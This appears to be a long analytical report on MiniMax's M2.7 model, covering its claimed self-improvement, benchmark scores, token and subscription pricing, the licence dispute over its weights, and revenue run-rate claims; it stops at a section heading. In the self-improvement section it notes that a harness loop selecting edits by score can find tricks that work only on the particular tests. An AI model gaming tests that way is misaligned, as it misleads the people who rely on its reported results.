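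### Checking the three claims

For any claim that an AI system improved itself, it helps to ask what changed (the weights or only the harness) and who set the goal. It also matters whether the final test used held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in the improvement, and whether there was a control run without the loop. The published accounts give these answers for M2.7:

| | Research agent | Harness loop | Competitions |
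|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Code and settings for training runs | The harness | M2.7's notes and the small models it trained |
| Who set the goal | Researchers | MiniMax | MiniMax, using OpenAI's benchmark |
| Held-out test | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| Control run without the loop | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The lack of a held-out test is most serious for the harness loop, because M2.7 chose which changes to keep based on their scores. Suppose an agent passes each of 200 tests half the time, and someone tries 100 edits that make no difference. The agent will score 50% on average, but the luckiest of the 100 versions will probably score about 59%, which would look like an 18% relative improvement. The loop can also find tricks that work only on those particular tests.

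Other researchers have ways of dealing with this. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) requires a change to beat a margin for chance that depends on the number of tests. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) uses one group of tasks to produce changes, another to choose between them and a third for the final score. MiniMax may have taken similar precautions, but it hasn't described any.

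M2.7 picked its best model using validation data, and the medal depended on separate, held-out test data. But the experiment had no control, such as a run in which M2.7 had the same 24 hours but its notes were deleted after every round. MiniMax points out that the medal rate rose steadily over the 24 hours, but it would tend to rise anyway, because M2.7 had more attempts to choose from as time passed. The experiment shows that M2.7 is good at machine-learning work when it has a day to try things, but not how much it gained from its notes and self-criticism.

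### How other teams tested the same idea

OpenAI said GPT-5.3 Codex also had a part in its own development. Early versions helped the Codex team debug the training, handle deployment and assess how the model did in tests, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. MiniMax's research agent had a similar role, and in both cases the evidence is mainly the developers' own impression that the work went faster.

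Xu's (2026) harness experiment in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* is much easier to judge. Xu started with a 49-line harness and let a model with fixed weights edit it over five rounds. The model worked inside the harness it was editing, so an improvement could help it make the next one. Each round used new tasks from five benchmarks, and Xu compared the final harness with the original on held-out tasks.

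OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.95 points and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gained 5.26. Three independent runs with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within a point of each other, so its gain is unlikely to be luck. The resulting harnesses did about as well as Codex and Claude Code, which professional engineers built. Weaker models benefited less. GLM-5.3-Flash gained under two points, and GPT-5.6 Luna finished below its starting score.

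GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 9% of its starting score, well short of MiniMax's 30%. But Xu's harness had to work for five kinds of task, and larger gains are possible on one kind. According to 虎嗅网, a method called ELITE raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs, from 60.0% to 85.6%. MiniMax's figure is therefore believable for its own programming tests. It is a poor guide to what a customer would gain on other work, especially since Xu notes that earlier studies found such gains shrank or vanished on new tasks.

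AIDE², an agent for AI research, comes closer to what MiniMax wants from its research agent. It worked on its own code for eight days and found seven successive improvements to its search strategy, memory and handling of context. 虎嗅网 reports that it matched or beat a hand-tuned research agent on four held-out benchmarks. Its creators still supplied the hidden tests used to decide which changes to keep.

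### Whether this is self-evolution

MiniMax expects self-evolution to move gradually towards "full autonomy", with AI handling data, training, model design and evaluation "without human involvement". The usual objection is that M2.7 did something much more limited. AI Beat (2026) stresses that the model did not retrain itself in the harness loop, and Daily Dose of Data Science's *MiniMax M2.7* notes that the model's weights never changed during the loop.

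The objection is correct about the harness loop and the competitions. The research agent is less clear, because M2.7 fixed and configured training runs, which change weights. But people planned those experiments, and MiniMax hasn't identified any ability of the finished model that came from the agent's work, so M2.7 was more like a capable assistant on the project than a system redesigning itself.

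Other researchers also use the term "self-evolution". *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness self-evolution" for lasting changes to the harness of a model whose weights stay fixed, and *HarnessBank* (2026) defines the term the same way. MiniMax's harness loop fits this definition, but the company also uses "self-evolution of the model", which suggests more than it has shown.

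"Recursive" self-improvement also requires the improved system to get better at making further improvements. MiniMax calls its harness work "recursive scaffold upgrades", but it doesn't say whether M2.7 worked inside the harness it was editing, as Xu's models did, or whether later rounds produced better ideas than early ones. 虎嗅网's informal scale puts an agent that makes lasting changes to its own harness at level 2, a model that helps change its own weights at level 3, and full recursive self-improvement at level 4.

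Level 3 has some experimental evidence. In the Self-Rewriting project, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights and improved for eight rounds in a row, gaining 6.6 points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models gained nothing or made themselves worse.

MiniMax still needs its researchers, even with its later models. According to 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026), Yan Junjie said on 6 December 2026 that the whole company concentrated on language models after a setback with M3, the generation that followed M2.7. He added that MiniMax had rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure over the past year. When MiniMax announced M4 that month, it said it considers the model a leader among Chinese and open-source systems on tasks including recursive self-improvement.

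## How well M2.7 performs and how to read its scores

In *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax compares M2.7 with M2.5 and four rival models on 23 tests. M2.7 beats M2.5 on 22 of them but has the top score on only one, Multi-SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. MiniMax lists no score for Gemini 3.1 Pro on that test. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing who wrote and ran each test.

### Who wrote and ran the tests

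Eight of the tests are public ones that MiniMax ran itself. Another seven are what it calls internal tests, which outsiders cannot rerun or inspect. For the last eight, MiniMax cites the methods of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Kind | M2.5 | M2.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | Public | 55.4 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 57.7 |
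| Multi-SWE-bench (software repairs) | Public | 51.3 | 52.7 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | Public | 51.7 | 57.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Public | 76.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole code project) | Internal | 26.6 | 39.8 | 43.7 | 46.8 |
| RISE (web research) | Internal | 50.2 | 64.3 | 68.5 | 63.3 |
| MEWC v2 (Excel problems) | Internal | 49.8 | 63.3 | 62.0 | 76.5 |
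| Finance Modeling Pro (Excel models) | Internal | 33.8 | 57.0 | 69.0 | 75.3 |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | Outside | 35.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Outside | 19.0 | 28.0 | 36.7 | 41.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Outside | 85.2 | 81.8 | 89.1 | 87.5 |

M2.7's average gain over M2.5 is about twice as large on the seven internal tests, which only MiniMax can check, as on the others. It is 11.2 points on the internal tests, 4.9 on the eight public ones and 5.9 on the eight with outside methods. Averaging points across such different tests is crude, but the medians (13.2, 3.7 and 5.8) follow the same pattern.

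MiniMax probably didn't rig the tests, since M2.7 doesn't come first on any of the seven, and a company trying to flatter its model would presumably have arranged at least one win. It more likely wrote tests for the skills it wanted and then built training exercises for the same skills. It attributes the NL2Repo gain to new training data on complete code projects. Customers whose work resembles those exercises may see a similar gain, but others will probably see something closer to the public results.

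MiniMax also had some choice in how it ran the public tests. It ran four of the programming tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, for every model except GPT-5.4, which it ran in OpenAI's Codex. For Terminal-Bench, it took some rivals' scores from their makers' reports. MiniMax says it ran every rival in its strongest configuration, but it lists GPT-5.4 at "high" reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis tested that model at a higher setting, "xhigh", where it might have scored a little better than MiniMax's table shows.

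### Where M2.7 improved on M2.5

M2.7 gained only 0.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, which could easily be chance. Vals AI, another independent tester, gives M2.7's score on a related test a margin of two points either way (*MiniMax M2.7*, 2026). MiniMax averaged four runs, which reduces random variation between runs but not the effect of which problems happen to be in the test.

In its launch post, MiniMax described M2.7's SWE-bench Pro score as "nearly approaching Opus's best level". This is accurate, but all five current models in the comparison scored between 54.2 and 57.7, so the test barely separates them. Terminal-Bench separates them much better, and M2.7 came last of the five on that test, 18 points behind GPT-5.4.

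M2.7's large gains are in office work and in building whole projects. It gained 23.2 points on Finance Modeling Pro, which is graded using experts' marking schemes, and 13.5 on the Excel problems. Most of the series' progress in web research came before M2.7. BrowseComp scores rose by 33.8 points between M2 and M2.7, but only 1.5 of those points came after M2.5. On GDPval-AA, however, 15 of the 16 points gained came with M2.7.

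Only the MMLU-Pro score fell, by 3.4 points, and MiniMax does not explain why. It says that "every benchmark in this set improves" from M2 to M2.7, but the set contains only the eleven tests on which it had scores for all three versions, and cannot include MMLU-Pro. Heavy training on agent work may have reduced the model's general knowledge somewhat, which would be an ordinary side effect.

It could also be an error in the table. M2.5's listed score on MMLU-Pro, 85.2, is identical to its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so someone may have copied the wrong number. MiniMax also says it followed version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's index for this test, but that version had dropped MMLU-Pro. Even if M2.5's score is wrong, M2.7 still looks weaker on general knowledge than on science. Vals AI ranked it 48th of 93 models on MMLU-Pro and 11th of 95 on GPQA.

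### What Artificial Analysis found

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. In *MiniMax M2.7: Everything you need to know* (2026), published a week after the launch, it gave M2.7 a score of 50, up from 42 for M2.5. M2.7 tied with GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and came just ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which scored 47.

Artificial Analysis's results also make it possible to check five rows of MiniMax's table. Design for Online, a directory of AI models, lists its separate scores for M2.7 and for M2.5:

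| Test | MiniMax's table | Gain | Artificial Analysis | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.0 to 28.0 | 9.0 | 19.1 to 28.1 | 9.0 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 43.0 to 47.0 | 4.0 | 42.6 to 47.0 | 4.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 72.0 to 76.0 | 4.0 | 71.6 to 75.7 | 4.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 85.2 to 89.8 | 4.6 | 84.8 to 87.4 | 2.6 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 65.0 to 72.0 | 7.0 | 66.0 to 68.7 | 2.7 |

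The first three rows agree almost exactly. In the other two, MiniMax reports a higher score for M2.7 and a gain about two to two and a half times as large. M2.5's score on AA-LCR is also in doubt, because MiniMax's launch figures for that model, which NVIDIA reproduces, list 69.5 rather than 65.0. From 69.5, the gain would be 2.5 points, close to what Artificial Analysis found.

One of the largest changes in M2.7 was a drop in its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly. It fell by 55 percentage points to 34%, lower than the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (46%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (50%).

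M2.7 achieved this mostly by declining more questions, rather than by getting many more right. The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) gives that model 25% right answers and a hallucination rate of 88%, or 25 right, 66 wrong and 9 declined per 100 questions. M2.7's overall score of +1 and its 34% hallucination rate imply about 26 right, 25 wrong and 49 declined. This is an improvement for a business that would act on a wrong answer, though the business still has to find the missing fact elsewhere.

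M2.7 also did worse than M2.5 on τ²-Bench, which simulates a telecom help desk. The model talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to solve a problem. It passes only if the problem is solved at the end, for example if the customer's mobile data works. M2.5 scored 95.3% and M2.7 scored 84.8%, so M2.7 failed about 12 more of the 114 tasks. MiniMax's table does not include this test. A company running customer support on M2.5 would have had good reason to try M2.7 on its own cases before switching.

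### The tokens behind the scores

M2.7 wrote about 87 million tokens to complete the index's tests, 55% more than M2.5's 56 million. Although MiniMax had not changed its price per token, the cost of running the tests rose 41%, from $125 to $176. A customer moving the same workload from M2.5 to M2.7 would have faced a similar rise, and MiniMax would have earned more revenue.

Some of the improvement in scores may come from this extra writing, because a reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers and can often do better by working for longer. Raschka (2026) makes the general point in *AA Intelligence Index* that a difference in scores cannot show which change in a model caused it, because training, reasoning settings and the computing used at the time of use all affect the result.

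M2.7 was still cheap for its score. GLM-5 cost $547 to reach the same 50 points, about three times as much, and Kimi K2.5 cost $371 to reach 47. These totals are more useful to a buyer than prices per token because they also account for how much each model writes.

### Turning office-work ratings into win rates

The GDPval-AA scores in MiniMax's table are rescaled Elo ratings, not percentages of correct answers. Elo is a rating system from chess in which a player's rating rises after wins and falls after losses. In GDPval-AA, models prepare documents such as presentations and analyses, and an automated judge compares pairs of results. Artificial Analysis gave M2.7 a rating of 1494. Subtracting 500 and dividing by 20 gives 49.7, close to the 50.0 in the table, and the same formula reproduces the scores for M2.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

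The rescaling hides how much the differences matter. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of wins for model A against model B is:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. M2.5 had a rating of 1203, or 291 less than M2.7, so M2.7's expected share is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.7275)), or 84%. The other March ratings give these results:

| Opponent | Rating | M2.7's expected share of wins |
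|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 1203 | 84% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1283 | 77% |
| GLM-5 | 1406 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1606 | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1667 | 27% |

M2.7 scores 50 in MiniMax's table, only five points behind Opus 4.6, but it would be expected to lose about two out of three direct comparisons between them. Its lead over M2.5 is very large for a model released 34 days later.

That lead calls for some caution because M2.7 had trained on exercises made from GDPval tasks, and because the judge was another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose preferences may differ from a manager's or client's. Artificial Analysis later replaced the single judge with a panel of three models.

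### Other testers and hands-on reports

Vals AI mainly tests models on professional work such as law, finance and medicine. In March, M2.7 scored 60.14% on its combined index, plus or minus about two points, and ranked 12th of 36 models. It did best in programming and science, ranking 10th of 62 on SWE-bench, and reasonably well on LegalBench, at 14th of 113. It ranked 19th of 40 as a finance agent, 30th of 47 on medical coding and 70th of 100 on tax questions. The finance ranking suggests that M2.7 may still be only average at that work, even if the 23-point gain in MiniMax's own finance test reflects a large improvement.

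Kilo, which sells a programming tool that offers M2.7, ran two tests of its own. M2.7 scored 86.2% on PinchBench, a test of agent work, placing fifth, within 1.2 points of Opus 4.6. On Kilo Bench, it completed 47% of 89 programming tasks, placing second according to daily.dev's summary. It read about 2.8 million tokens per attempt, more than any other model Kilo tested, and tended to read a lot of code before acting. This helped with problems that required understanding a whole project, but it ran out of time on some hard tasks.

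Kilo also compared the two models' work directly in *We Tested MiniMax M2.7 Against Claude Opus 4.6*. In the security part, both had to repair a program with known weaknesses. M2.7 found the same problems as Opus in the examples Kilo describes, but its repairs were less thorough. Opus limited repeated attempts to log in, register or reset a password, while M2.7 limited only logins. Where the program ran code supplied by users, Opus replaced the feature with a safe version and M2.7 switched it off. M2.7 also used a weaker way to protect passwords, though its output mentioned a better one.

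This is a single comparison by a company with an interest in selling access to both models. But it shows a difference that pass rates can miss, since two repairs can both stop an attack while one leaves the customer much more work. M2.7 did less well on AcademiClaw, an agent test from the research group GAIR. Codesota, which collects benchmark results, lists it last of six models on that test, with 37.5% of tasks passed.

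### Where M2.7 stands in late 2026

M2.7 did not stay MiniMax's best model for long. M3 came out on 31 May, three days after the company's revenue statement, and scored 55 on the index where M2.7 had 50, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026). The scores since then look like a collapse:

| Index version | M2.5 | M2.7 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January to June 2026 | 42 | 50 | 55 |
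| 4.1, from June 2026 | 34 | 38 | 44 |
| 5.0.1, from November 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | 19 |

The same model can score 50 in March and 38 in the summer because Artificial Analysis replaced the tests with harder ones as the best models approached full marks. Version 4.1 dropped IFBench because it no longer distinguished the leading models, and added harder tests of command-line work and customer service. In January, version 4.0 had also made the tests harder, which cut the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat.

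Comparisons within one version are still valid. In the summer, M2.7 scored 38, four points above M2.5 and six below M3. The best model available then, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56. By November, Artificial Analysis had marked M2.7 as deprecated and recommended M3 instead. Its current list of MiniMax models contains only M3, at 19, and M3.1-Flash, at 29. The median for models comparable to M3 is 23. Since M2.7 trailed M3 on both earlier versions, it would probably score below 19 today.

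Vals AI has also revised its index. In November, Alibaba's Qwen 4 Max scored 63.20% on version 2.2, according to Vals AI's *Qwen 4 Max* (2026). M2.7 scored only three points lower in March, but on different tests, so the small gap does not mean that the two models are close. The March results are the relevant ones for judging MiniMax's spring sales, because they compare M2.7 with the models customers could buy at the time.

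## How M2.7 is sold

MiniMax sells M2.7 by the token through its API and for a fixed fee through subscriptions. It also runs the model in its own apps. Companies that want to run M2.7 commercially on their own chips need a licence from MiniMax, which may charge for it. The mix of revenue sources matters for judging the company's growth because heavier use brings in more money from API customers but not necessarily from subscribers.

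### Paying by the token

MiniMax's *Pay as You Go* price list gives these prices in dollars per million tokens:

| | M2.5 | M2.7 | M2.7-highspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Output | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Writing input to the cache | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Reading input from the cache | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The highspeed version is the same model served faster. For M2.5, MiniMax advertised 50 tokens a second for the standard version and 100 for the fast one.

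The cache prices matter most for agents. An agent resends the whole text of its session with every request, so the model receives the same files and tool results dozens of times. If the server has kept the keys and values it calculated for that text, it can skip most of the work of processing the text again, and MiniMax charges a fifth of the normal input price.

Reading from the cache costs twice as much for M2.7 as for M2.5. An example shows how much this adds. M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens on each SWE-bench Verified task, according to the MiniMax figures in SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*. Suppose a coding session on M2.7 is about that size. The agent makes 70 requests, and the text grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, so the average request contains 50,000. That makes 3.5 million input tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. The model also writes 40,000 tokens. With caching,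 the session costs:

- 3.4 million tokens read from the cache × $0.06 = $0.204
- 0.1 million tokens written to the cache × $0.375 = $0.038
- 0.04 million output tokens × $1.20 = $0.048

The total is $0.29. It would be $1.10 without caching and $0.19 at M2.5's cache price. A customer who moved this session from M2.5 to M2.7 would pay about 54% more, even if M2.7 used no more tokens.

The highspeed version would cost $0.34, only 17% more than the standard one, because its higher prices don't apply to cached text.

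CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* (2026) put M2.7's average cost with caching at about $0.06 per million tokens, but that is the price of cached input alone. The session above averages about $0.08, and a session with more new text or longer answers would average more.

CIW points out that developers can connect M2.7 to tools such as Claude Code and Cursor by changing a setting, and can switch to a competitor just as easily.

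### Subscriptions

At the start of March, MiniMax sold a subscription called the Coding Plan, which limited how many prompts (user instructions) subscribers could send in any five hours. By the time M2.7 came out, the plan had become the Token Plan, which counted requests to the model instead and added allowances for speech, images, music and video on the higher tiers. Prices stayed the same, and each prompt in the old allowance became 15 requests in the new one.

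Counting requests instead of prompts could make a big difference to someone using agents. If an agent makes 70 requests to handle one prompt, that prompt would use 1% of the cheapest plan's old allowance of 100 prompts, but almost 5% of the new allowance of 1,500 requests.

MiniMax offered six international tiers in April. The last two columns below use the example session to compare them with the API:

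| Plan | Monthly price | Requests per 5 hours | Sessions the same money buys through the API | API price of one full 5-hour allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | $10 | 1,500 | 35 | $6 |
| Plus | $20 | 4,500 | 69 | $19 |
| Max | $50 | 15,000 | 173 | $62 |
| Plus-Highspeed | $40 | 4,500 | 119 | $22 |
| Max-Highspeed | $80 | 15,000 | 237 | $72 |
| Ultra-Highspeed | $150 | 30,000 | 444 | $145 |

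Paying for a year cost as much as ten months.

A developer who runs two such sessions every working day, or about 44 a month, would pay nearly $13 through the API but $10 for Starter. Someone who runs five a month would pay about $1.50 through the API, so the subscription would be poor value. MiniMax does better from the light user, who pays $10 for very little computing, than from the heavy user, whose computing can cost the company more than the fee.

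The allowances were generous enough for this to be a real risk. One five-hour Max allowance, used in full, would cost $62 through the API, more than the plan's monthly price. A month has 144 five-hour periods, so someone who kept several agents running around the clock on Starter could use almost $900 worth of tokens for $10. These figures are based on list prices rather than MiniMax's costs, but few businesses could afford many such customers. BestHub's *MiniMax M2.7 Review*, which covers the Chinese plans, reports that a weekly quota applied from 23 March, five days after the launch.

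Subscriptions also help explain why MiniMax's revenue grew much more slowly than token use up to February. Revenue rose when people subscribed or upgraded, but not when existing subscribers used more of their allowance.

MiniMax sold separate plans in China. In May, the three standard tiers cost ¥29, ¥49 and ¥119 a month and allowed 600, 1,500 and 4,500 requests per five hours. They had the same names as the international tiers but much smaller allowances. MiniMax received somewhat less from a subscriber in China than from one abroad with the same allowance. At about seven yuan to the dollar, 1,500 requests per five hours cost $7 a month in China and $10 abroad, and 4,500 cost $17 in China and $20 abroad.

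When M3 arrived at the end of May, MiniMax stopped offering the Starter and Plus-Highspeed tiers to new customers. In its *Token Plan Migration Guide*, MiniMax promised existing subscribers that their M2.7 allowances would not shrink. The new tiers cost $20, $50 and $120, according to its *Token Plan* page, and text, images, speech and music shared one quota.

MiniMax also began to deduct usage from the quota at API prices. Under the spring plans, a request containing 150,000 tokens had counted the same as one containing 500. The new method ties subscribers' usage limits more closely to what it costs to serve them. MiniMax's terms for the M Plan, a later version of the subscription, describe the plan as a product for individual, interactive use and recommend the API for production, meaning software that a business runs for its customers or staff.

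MiniMax also offers M2.7 in MiniMax Agent, its app for handing tasks to an agent. The app's revenue falls under AI-native products, so sales of M2.7 can appear in both of MiniMax's revenue lines.

### The release of the weights

M2.5 had open weights from the start, but M2.7 launched on 18 March as a closed model. CIW saw this as a change of strategy by a newly listed company. In its view, free models had attracted developers, but giving away the best one undercut the API business investors were counting on.

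The weights came out on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, about three and a half weeks later. NVIDIA's page for MiniMax M2.7 dates the release to 11 April 2026. Some sources give 12 April, probably because an afternoon release in the United States falls on the next day in Shanghai.

Anyone could now download M2.7, but its licence was much stricter than M2.5's. MiniMax (2026) had given M2.5's users a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use, change and distribute the model, with no ban on commercial use. They had to include the licence and a copyright notice with any copies they shared, and they could not use the model for military purposes or to cause several kinds of harm.

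MiniMax (2026) allows non-commercial use of M2.7 without permission, but commercial users must get written authorization in advance and display "Built with MiniMax M2.7" on a website, in the product or in its documentation. The ban on military use remains.

The licence defines commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". It gives three examples: selling a product or service that relies on the model, using the model through an API to support a commercial product or operation, and deploying a modified version for a commercial purpose. The list is not exhaustive.

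An earlier version of the MiniMax licence in the M2.7 repository required commercial users only to display the model's name. A developer on Hugging Face pointed out that more permissive terms had been in place six hours before the release, which made the final licence look like a last-minute decision.

### The developers' complaint

Many developers rightly objected to the term "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition, requires a licence to allow use in any field, including business. On MiniMax's Hugging Face page, one critic called M2.7 "proprietary code with viewable weights". Others rightly objected to MiniMax labelling the licence "modified MIT", since the MIT licence is one of the most permissive in common use. The label also caused practical confusion. NVIDIA's page still lists the licence as modified MIT and describes the model as ready for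 commercial use.

In another discussion on the MiniMax page, a developer asked whether they needed permission to download M2.7 and use it to write a commercial application. They would be selling the application, not access to the model. But the original licence's definition of commercial use covered uses intended for commercial advantage. That arguably includes writing software to sell, and the licence made no exception for it.

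One commenter went further and imagined someone using M2.7 at the weekend to fix a fault in Linux, the free operating system. If companies later ran the corrected version, the commenter argued, Linux itself would contain code that broke the licence. That seems to read too much into the licence, which restricts use of the model and works derived from it but doesn't mention code the model writes. A program written with M2.7 is not obviously a derivative of M2.7, any more than a letter is a derivative of the word processor. Still, a company's lawyers might prefer a model that avoids the issue.

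### MiniMax's reply

Ryan Lee, who leads developer relations at MiniMax, replied in the same discussion, admitting that "modified MIT" had been a poor choice of words and saying the label had been changed. Lee said that personal use was free and business use was "not necessarily paid", but that companies should write to MiniMax first. Lee also described "real internal disagreement" over whether to release the weights at all, and warned that a backlash would make it harder to argue for the next release.

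Lee said the restriction on commercial use was about quality. Other companies had been hosting MiniMax's models badly, for example by storing the parameters at too low a precision or formatting requests wrongly. Some had substituted a different model. Users of these services blamed MiniMax for the poor results.

This is a reasonable concern, but the licence also applies to careful hosts, and to companies that run the model privately, where a bad installation would not mislead the public. Several developers suggested that MiniMax use its trademark instead, so that anyone could host the model but only services that met its standards could use the MiniMax name.

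Competition on price probably mattered too. *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, describes how cloud companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud had begun selling cheap coding subscriptions based on open-weight models. A company that only hosts a model can charge less than the model's developer because it doesn't have to recover the cost of training.

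After the protests, MiniMax added a clause allowing free personal use, "including self-hosted deployment for coding" and developing applications, and free non-commercial research and teaching by non-profits and universities. Old Zhang's AI Learning quotes Lee as saying self-hosted coding is "absolutely allowed and free".

The clause largely answers the question for a person working alone, though it doesn't explicitly permit selling the finished application. It is much less useful to companies. A firm that installs M2.7 on its own server for 50 programmers would struggle to call this personal use, so it should still ask MiniMax for authorization.

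### What the licence changed for other hosts

Charging for access to M2.7 clearly meets the definition of commercial use, so a company that does this needs a deal with MiniMax. Ollama, which makes software for running models, obtained a commercial licence before offering M2.7 as a cloud service, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning.

M2.5 had faced much more competition. In February, the comparison site Price Per Token listed 13 providers for it. The cheapest, DeepInfra, charged $0.27 per million input tokens and $0.95 per million output tokens, which was 10% and 21% less than MiniMax. On 21 March, Price Per Token listed only MiniMax for M2.7. Two months later, LLM Reference's *MiniMax M2.7 on Novita AI* listed four providers, and Novita charged the same prices as MiniMax.

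The two sites may count providers differently, and M2.7's weights had been out for only six weeks by then. But one would expect M2.7 to have fewer sellers and no discount at Novita, because every host needs MiniMax's permission. MiniMax can refuse a host that would undercut it, or charge a fee that leaves little room for a discount. Hosts could still sell M2.5 without permission, so customers who cared most about price had an alternative. This evidence doesn't establish whether the stricter terms raised MiniMax's revenue.

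MiniMax relaxed the terms with M3, though it kept the same definition of commercial use. Under the MiniMax Community License, a business whose products using the model bring in up to $20 million a year no longer has to negotiate. It only needs to send one notice by email and display "Built with MiniMax M3". Above that amount, a business needs written authorization.

The change gives small firms a reason to build on M3 while keeping MiniMax's control over large hosts. M3's licence is still stricter than the one for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Old Zhang's AI Learning, the Kimi licence requires only a visible label, and only from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. M3's terms do not apply to M2.7. One developer on Hugging Face, who wanted to use M2.7 professionally, asked Lee to extend them to it.

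## Checking the $300 million run rate against reported revenue

MiniMax's accounts support a run rate of about $300 million in late May. The company recorded revenue of about $75 million for April to June, or $301 million a year, and sales in late May were probably a little above the quarter's average. The accounts give weaker support to the claim that ARR had more than doubled in two months, because sales were probably already well above $150 million a year by late March.

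### What MiniMax said in May

Yun Yeyi made the claim in a television interview a few days before M3 came out. In the recording on Dailymotion, Yun says that ARR "more than doubled in past two months" and that this was probably more than the company had expected. Yun doesn't give a dollar figure.

MiniMax said on 28 May that its ARR had grown by more than 100% in two months. Jiemian's report on the statement gave no new dollar figure and noted only that ARR had passed $150 million in February. The $300 million figure appears in news summaries such as AllMind's *MiniMax Revenue More Than Doubles To At Least $300 Million*. It is exactly twice the February figure, so journalists most likely calculated it themselves. That would also explain the words "at least", since MiniMax had said "more than" about both the $150 million and the doubling.

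The dates in this calculation don't quite match, because two months before 28 May is 28 March, at least four weeks after the February figure. If ARR kept rising in March, it doubled from a higher base. Doubling from $200 million, for example, would have taken it past $400 million. MiniMax's statement therefore implies ARR of at least $300 million, and possibly a good deal more.

### How MiniMax calculates ARR

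MiniMax's interim results do not mention ARR. The company gives the figure on calls and in press statements, so it was not part of the half-year accounts that Ernst & Young reviewed. (A review is a lighter check than an audit.)

Management gave its clearest description of the method in August, when it said it had multiplied one week's revenue by 52, according to Huxiu's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* (2026). Huang Qingchun's *在座各位，谁还站MiniMax？* (2026) points out that most of the industry, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, multiplies a month's revenue by 12. It is unclear which method MiniMax used in February and May. If it used a month's revenue for the February figure and a week's for the May figure, the change of method could have added to the apparent growth.

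A week's revenue is a better basis for an annual run rate than a single day's. Suppose a company takes in $1 million on each weekday, when programmers are at work, and $400,000 on each day of the weekend. Its weekly revenue is $5.8 million, or $302 million a year. Multiplying a weekday's revenue by 365 would give $365 million.

One good week can make ARR misleadingly high. If a company normally takes in $5 million a week and a product launch raises that to $8 million for one week, annualizing the launch week gives an ARR of $416 million. Annualizing the average of the four weeks that include the launch, $5.75 million, gives $299 million.

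Price changes cause a similar problem. According to 奇点湃's *MiniMax 的中报魔术* (2026), MiniMax launched M3 at the start of June at twice M2.7's API prices, then permanently halved M3's prices about a week later. An ARR based on that first week would have applied the launch prices to a full year.

Prepaid plans could distort the figure much more, depending on what MiniMax counts as a week's revenue. A year of the Plus subscription cost $200 in the spring. In its accounts, MiniMax spreads this over the year, at just under $4 a week. If it calculated ARR using the full payment in the week it arrived, one sale would add $10,400 ($200 × 52), and a promotion on yearly plans would greatly inflate the figure. MiniMax hasn't said which method it uses for ARR, though the word "revenue" suggests that it spreads the payments.

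Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has published annualized revenue figures based on both a month and a week. Its August revenue multiplied by 12 came to about $1.6 billion, while revenue from the last week of August multiplied by 52 came to more than $2 billion, at least 25% higher. Most of the difference probably reflects real growth, although Huxiu treats it as a sign of how flexible ARR is. Z.ai's API run rate rose from nearly $1 billion in July to $1.6 billion in August, and at that pace the last week of a month would be about 20% above the month's average.

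A weekly figure is therefore more current than a monthly one but easier to inflate. If the same 25% gap applied to MiniMax, an ARR of $800 million on the weekly method would be about $640 million on the monthly one.

ARR also suits token sales less well than subscriptions, because token customers can stop spending at any time. Huxiu adds that every extra request costs money to serve, whereas an extra customer for subscription software costs almost nothing. MiniMax's accounts give a rough idea of how much of its revenue resembles subscriptions. In the first half of 2026, it recognised 29% of its revenue ($34.1 million) gradually as it provided a service, down from 40% a year earlier. It recognised the rest at a single point in time, which should include most pay-as-you-go use and finished custom work.

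### What the quarterly figures support

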